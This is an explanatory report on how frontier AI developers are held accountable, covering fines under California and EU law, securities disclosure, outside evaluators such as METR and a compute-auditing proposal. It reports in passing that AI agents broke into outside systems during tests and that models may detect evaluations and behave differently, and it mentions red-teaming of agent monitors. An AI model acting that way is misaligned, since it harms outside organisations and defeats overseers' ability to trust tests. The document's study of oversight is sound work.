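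SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A sentence such as "we assess these risks and respond appropriately" might satisfy that requirement without prohibiting any conduct. If Calvin is right, California could receive a confidential summary showing a serious internal danger and still find that Anthropic had broken no promise. Anthropic could commit to a result, such as a record of every action its agents take, and still keep the flexibility Amodei defends by leaving the method open.

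Anthropic argued in its announcement that SB 53 would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). A developer can still abandon a threshold openly, because the law lets it change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### Comparing the fine with the gain

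Suppose a developer had revenue of $20 billion last year, and its framework requires two more months of safeguard work before it releases a model. If it releases the model now and falsely claims to have finished the work, it gains $200 million. Investigators have a 50% chance of discovering the false claim and proving it was false.

| Law | Largest fine | Expected fine | Chance of proof at which lying stops paying |
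|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.5 million | None is high enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | None is high enough |
| European Union | $600 million | $300 million | 33% |

California could count one episode as several violations, but the expected fine would exceed the gain only if it counted more than 400. The European fine is large enough only if regulators are willing to impose most of it. If they usually settle for half the maximum, the chance of proving a violation has to reach 67%.

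A developer caught lying can lose customers as well as pay a fine. If proof of the lie drove away customers worth $500 million, the expected loss would be at least $250 million under each of these laws, and the lie would no longer be profitable. A small fine can therefore deter a developer if customers take the finding behind it seriously, but not if they have no better alternative.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The European maximum fine depends on revenue in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the company's growth. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would limit a fine in 2026 to about $138 million. Revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the limit for a fine in 2027 to about $1 billion. In June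 2026, Anthropic proposed federal penalties that would be tied to worldwide revenue and rise with each repeated violation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 exposed it to much larger penalties. The prospectus it made public on 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One risk is that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic says "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

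Anthropic said less about what safety costs. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. It described the returns on this work as uncertain and did not disclose how much it spent, so readers could not calculate a safety budget. It also warned that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", a line quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

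Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration document, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it was careful. They can recover up to the difference between what they paid, capped at the offering price, and what the shares are worth when they sue, excluding any loss in value that had other causes.

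Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a false safety statement came to light and pushed the price down to $73, the buyers could lose up to $9.8 billion, or $10 a share. But the shares opened at $111.50, so the price could fall by a quarter before Section 11 allowed any damages. People who bought at higher prices on the market would normally have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove that the company lied knowingly or recklessly.

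Securities law therefore requires companies to publish, penalizes false statements severely, and gives lawyers a financial reason to look for them. But disclosures can still be vague. A warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is almost impossible to prove false, and it protects the company against later claims that it hid the danger. Careful and careless developers would both include such a warning, so even 93 pages of them should barely change an outsider's estimate of the risk.

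Statements about particular facts, by contrast, can create liability. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Once Anthropic believed it had met its AI research threshold, it therefore had a strong reason to tell investors so instead of repeating that it might soon meet it. Opinions can create liability too. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A prospectus could invite such a claim if it had a gap like the one between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

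But these rules protect investors' money, so a company faces little penalty under them for a false statement that endangers the public without lowering the share price. Investors who want a more careful company also can't outvote the founders, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz explains.

### Voluntary reports and the White House accord

Developers also publish safety information that no law requires. Anthropic's risk reports contain more analysis than SB 53 requires, and OpenAI regularly reports unexpected behaviour by its models. Such reports can cover near misses that the law leaves out. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only in certain circumstances. As far as outsiders know, the attack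 on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California.

A voluntary incident report can be quite precise about dates, systems and what the model did. But the developer decides which behaviour was unexpected and which incidents to include, so outsiders cannot tell whether a report with few incidents is complete. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, even in voluntary statements, but for a first offence it usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine.

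On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Breaking the accord could embarrass a company, particularly if the auditor published its findings, but the company would risk little else unless it had also repeated its promises in a prospectus, a legal framework or a contract.

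### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a careful developer publishes 20 dated, measurable commitments and has a 5% chance of missing each one by accident. Its chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that promises only "appropriate measures" has almost no chance of a provable breach. If regulators punish every miss, they will penalise the company that made specific commitments.

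Anthropic's two frameworks fit this pattern, though the company cites flexibility as its reason. Outsiders can still read its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, but those promises have much less legal force than they would have had in the compliance framework.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) sees early frameworks as drafts to improve with use. He warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could obstruct progress. He suggests that critics focus less on a framework's rigor and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it lists. Companies would probably list fewer open questions if each one could become evidence against them.

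Legislators can respond by requiring the detail. The European code requires measurable levels of risk, so promising "appropriate measures" is not enough. This works only if regulators know enough to reject a poor definition, and it removes some of the flexibility that Karnofsky wants to preserve. A law can also distinguish accidents from lies, as SB 53 partly does by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. The careful developer in the example could then admit a missed date without facing a penalty for a false statement, though it might still face one for breaking its framework.

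Kierans and colleagues also reply that vague wording may not protect a developer from an ordinary lawsuit after an accident. American courts decide whether a company was negligent by asking what was reasonable, and common practice does not settle the matter. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although many tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could similarly ask whether a cheap safeguard would have prevented an AI accident, whatever the developer had promised. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of risk management can reduce a company's liability. This gives developers a reason to keep such records, but the incentive is strongest for accidents that leave an identifiable victim and a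 solvent company, and it is uncertain how courts will apply these principles to AI.

The objection is therefore a good argument against fining companies for every missed promise, but a weaker one against punishing lies, because a developer can avoid penalties for lying without making its promises vaguer.

### How far developers answer only to themselves

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares frontier developers' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements for overseeing technology, including US medical device regulation and international nuclear inspections. It rates each on six qualities taken from political theory. It defines accountability as requiring that outsiders can observe what a company does, and that an independent body can compel the company to justify its conduct and can impose consequences.

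| Arrangement | Accountability |
|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong |
| International nuclear inspections | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate |
| Algorithms used in criminal sentencing | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing |

The voluntary commitments failed on four of the six qualities, the worst result in the group. Rost calls them self-referential because developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. He cites Anthropic's revision of its policy in May 2025, when no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose a penalty.

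The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Rost asks others to repeat them. He acknowledges that he cannot tell whether voluntary commitments did badly because AI models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. Some of his claims are too strong for late 2026, because California can now penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, and METR has checked some of Anthropic's claims against internal data. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the government can sometimes impose consequences without relying on a company's own rules. The finding still holds for the thresholds, which developers continue to write themselves under all three laws.

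Rost's rating of the EU AI Act partly reflects delays in member states, only three of which had designated both required national authorities by early 2025. These delays matter less for frontier models, because the EU's central AI Office supervises them. His more serious doubt is whether disclosure can restore oversight when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour. Anthropic told investors that this possibility is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A developer that publishes a misleading score from such a test has not lied, and a penalty for false statements would not help it measure the danger more accurately.

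## Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

Penalties for false statements deter a developer only if someone else can discover that a statement is false. Outside evaluators, who test AI models or examine developers' safety practices, do much of this work. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. How much evaluators can confirm depends on what they are checking and what the developer lets them see.

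| What the evaluator checks | Access needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The model, the questions, the scoring method and enough time to repeat the test | Whether it was the right test |
| The choice of tests | A list of every test the developer ran or dropped, and details of how it trained the model | Whether some other test would have found a danger |
| Compliance with a framework | Dated internal records and private interviews with staff | Whether the framework demands enough |
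| A compute figure | Logs of chip use, with samples of the code and data behind them | What the computing achieved |
| A judgement that risk is low | The developer's test results, internal records, unpublished evidence and reasoning | Whether other experts would weigh the evidence in the same way |

Even repeating a test takes time that evaluators often don't get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra for five business days before the model's release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short period wouldn't weaken a finding that the model has a dangerous ability, but if SecureBio finds none, it may just have run out of time.

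Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem more generally, writing that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so they propose a common way of describing levels of access. If each evaluation included such a description, readers could distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from a brief one.

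Some dangers arise before a model is released, so evaluators also need access to unreleased models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Internal records can reveal things that no test of a model would. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in,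 from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident while preparing records for an outsider. A company has a reason to check its files more carefully when it knows someone else will read them.

Evaluators can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that the testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company.

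### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had taken this role, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

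Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it tries to share architectural details when a question requires them. Enforceable agreements bind the six evaluators, and other METR staff cannot see their work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

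METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
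|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. That is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means SecureBio's move to a higher tier depends on the company it is reviewing.

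Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which files they may open, whereas Anthropic selected METR and negotiated the terms. However, METR can publish what it finds, while American bank examiners' reports are confidential.

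Anthropic also lists four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models should meet, which Infobae summarises as expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Independence and access are hard to combine when the company being evaluated grants the access, because even an evaluator that refuses the company's money needs its cooperation to do the work.

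### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Shortly before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

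Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

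Anthropic's reply is compatible with much of the Reuters account. The company did want the right to approve some evaluators, and it still has that right under the first tier.

A developer's right to approve reviews before publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators write 70 favourable reviews and 30 unfavourable ones, and developers block 20 of the unfavourable ones. Of the 80 reviews that readers see, 87.5% are favourable, compared with 70% of all those written. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many reviews the developers had blocked.

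The companies say they worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The concern is reasonable, since even a careful evaluator can have information stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had not accessed any sensitive information.

Some of the proposed precautions would make evaluations less useful. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Staff would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague, and METR had asked developers to allow private interviews. The ban would make it harder for the same evaluators to compare developers.

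### OpenAI's arrangements and the three dismissals

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. After Anthropic published its terms, *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware) noted that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, so a shorter investigation would have relied on the incomplete set.

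METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they stood by their findings and that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from nonpublic information that OpenAI redacted. But they acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. Evaluators who depend on an invitation may therefore soften a report even if no one tells them to.

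At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, by his account, OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

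OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including to keep working with outside assessors.

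Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it has not published the evidence from its investigation. Both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in defending their own actions.

In either case, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly to evaluators. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell how much is safe to say, and the simplest way to avoid trouble is to say little. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared this effect on the company's culture. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may share with assessors. Anthropic's staff have such a rule, which lets them talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, with listed exceptions.

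### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before METR got an office at Anthropic, it had reviewed several of the company's accounts of its own risks. For the first review, in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In a second review, METR (2026) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but the reasoning was weak in several places. METR's main objection was that the model might have noticed it was being tested, which would make the reassuring results less meaningful.

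Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They state that the company made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

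This agreement is useful evidence, but the review was relatively light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument and judge whether its conclusion follows, but they can't easily discover a relevant fact that the company left out, such as the fourth break-in that Anthropic's first search had missed.

The argument they reviewed also depends on probabilities that Anthropic expresses in words. One danger is that a model has unnoticed harmful aims that affect all its behaviour. Anthropic calls severe cases of this "very unlikely" and considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in such a case. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 2% chance of a severe case and a 70% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which leaves a risk of 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%. Another might take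 them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves a risk of 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%, almost four times as high.

METR, which had much deeper access for its November review of the section on automated research, also agreed that the risk was low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because a model can reach a warning level before it becomes likely to cause a disaster, so an outsider should ask an evaluator about the threshold and the risk separately.

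Reviews can lead developers to revise their documents, as well as change readers' opinions of them. After criticising the February report's conclusion about automated research, METR published an updated review that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR promised a further review if the revised report contained anything that materially affected its opinion.

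### How to audit a compute figure

Evaluators can check a developer's use of computing power more mechanically than its judgements about risk. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen described how such checks could work, as part of a proposal to slow AI development by moving computing power away from capability research.

The developer logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, which chips it used and when, its code and datasets, and any jobs it started. If an AI agent launched the job, the log identifies the agent. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the developer later uses the material for training. It also includes the conversation unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

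AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories. The developer also estimates how much of its computing power was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use. In the published report, it gives the shares, explains its method, estimates its error and lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

An auditor could start by comparing the chip-hours in the log with the chip-hours available. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the missing 2.4 million, about 7% of the total, should match the company's records of when chips were idle, such as during maintenance. If those records explain only half of the missing hours, the auditor has 1.2 million left to investigate.

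The random sample of about 30 non-capability projects in each report helps to find projects that the company mislabelled. If 10% of the computing labelled as non-capability work went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 is mislabelled is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance is about 45%, but new samples every two weeks would soon raise it. But a mislabelled project is difficult to recognise if the company writes the description, so the auditor also needs to see some of the underlying code and data.

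Dean and Larsen think this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a company under a binding limit would have strong reasons to evade it. The company could leave work out of the log, use computing power elsewhere or misclassify research. Executives could also lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is a forecast for a proposed system, and it assumes that companies adopt the measures and that the measures work as intended.

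If this error is six percentage points of all computing, an auditor could still verify a large slowdown but could not compare two developers' small safety budgets. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown cuts capability research from about two-thirds of all computing to 20%. The true figure after the cut would be between 14% and 26%, still far below two-thirds. But a reported 4% for non-capability research could be anything from zero to 10%. If the error is instead 6% of each reported figure, the 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

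Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements carry a penalty, first in their frameworks under California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then order more internal checks to avoid signing something false.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to report what the client wants. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the contract by reporting a violation.

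The economists worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the experiment changed several things together:

- The economists assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
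- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking implausibly good.

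Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so the difference came from their incentives and not just their character. The more accurate reports led plants to cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because the owners expected the regulator to act on the reports. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

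The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements if auditors still found it easier to invent readings than to take them.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have some of the same conflicts of interest as the auditors under Gujarat's old system, though not all of them.

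| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it could lose by upsetting the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant | Its next contract |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Nothing that the plant controls |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, while AI companies provide free use of their models | Access to unreleased models and internal data |
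| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture and Anthropic have each pledged at least $1 billion to develop safeguards | Accenture's wider business with Anthropic |

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is therefore less exposed to pressure from them than an auditor who depends on clients' fees. But METR has acknowledged that its access to the companies' unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

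Accenture's position is closer to the old Gujarat system. Apart from Faculty's evaluation work, Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and a harsh report could make those tools harder to sell. NPR found that the two companies' announcements did not address this possible conflict of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust them.

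Governments could apply much of the Gujarat design to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign qualified evaluators to them at random, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would achieve less if few organisations have the right skills, as is the case in AI. If only three evaluators can test for a certain danger, each will soon be assigned to the same developers again, and a developer may remember which of them was strict. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will often have had contact with the companies.

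Repeat checks would work well for test scores and chip logs, because two careful teams should get nearly the same answer. They would work less well for a judgement that risk is low. A second team that disagrees may have weighed the same evidence differently. A public body could not fairly cut the first team's pay over such a disagreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He thinks changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in this direction than California's SB 53 by requiring outside audits of large AI developers. A developer that must have an audit can no longer respond to an evaluator's demands by forgoing the audit.

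But audits were compulsory in Gujarat too, and under the old system auditors hid most of the violations. If companies can choose their own auditors, requiring audits even increases the demand for lenient ones. The effect of an audit law therefore depends heavily on who selects the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That gives developers a reason to seek certification, but if they could choose among several bodies, those bodies would have a reason to compete by being lenient. The state would have to notice the leniency and withdraw its approval. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct. An auditor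 caught lying would then have more to lose, although the company being audited could still pay the auditor.

### What an audit cannot settle

An evaluator can confirm every number in a safety report without learning whether the threshold is at the right level. For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help people develop novel biological weapons. Expert teams used the model on difficult research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what kind of higher score would have counted as crossing it.

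A second team could repeat the grading and get the same 15 days and the same low scores. But whether 15 days is too much help depends partly on how much risk the public is willing to accept, and an auditor has no more authority to decide that than the developer does.

Even a confirmed score may not predict what the model will do outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings that evaluators try. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary.

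Mallen nevertheless thinks some findings are meaningful. He believes there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing it to further a long-term goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, likewise considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety.

Outside evaluations provide weaker evidence if models recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, an independent evaluator who repeats the test will probably see the same behaviour and report that the developer's result was accurate.
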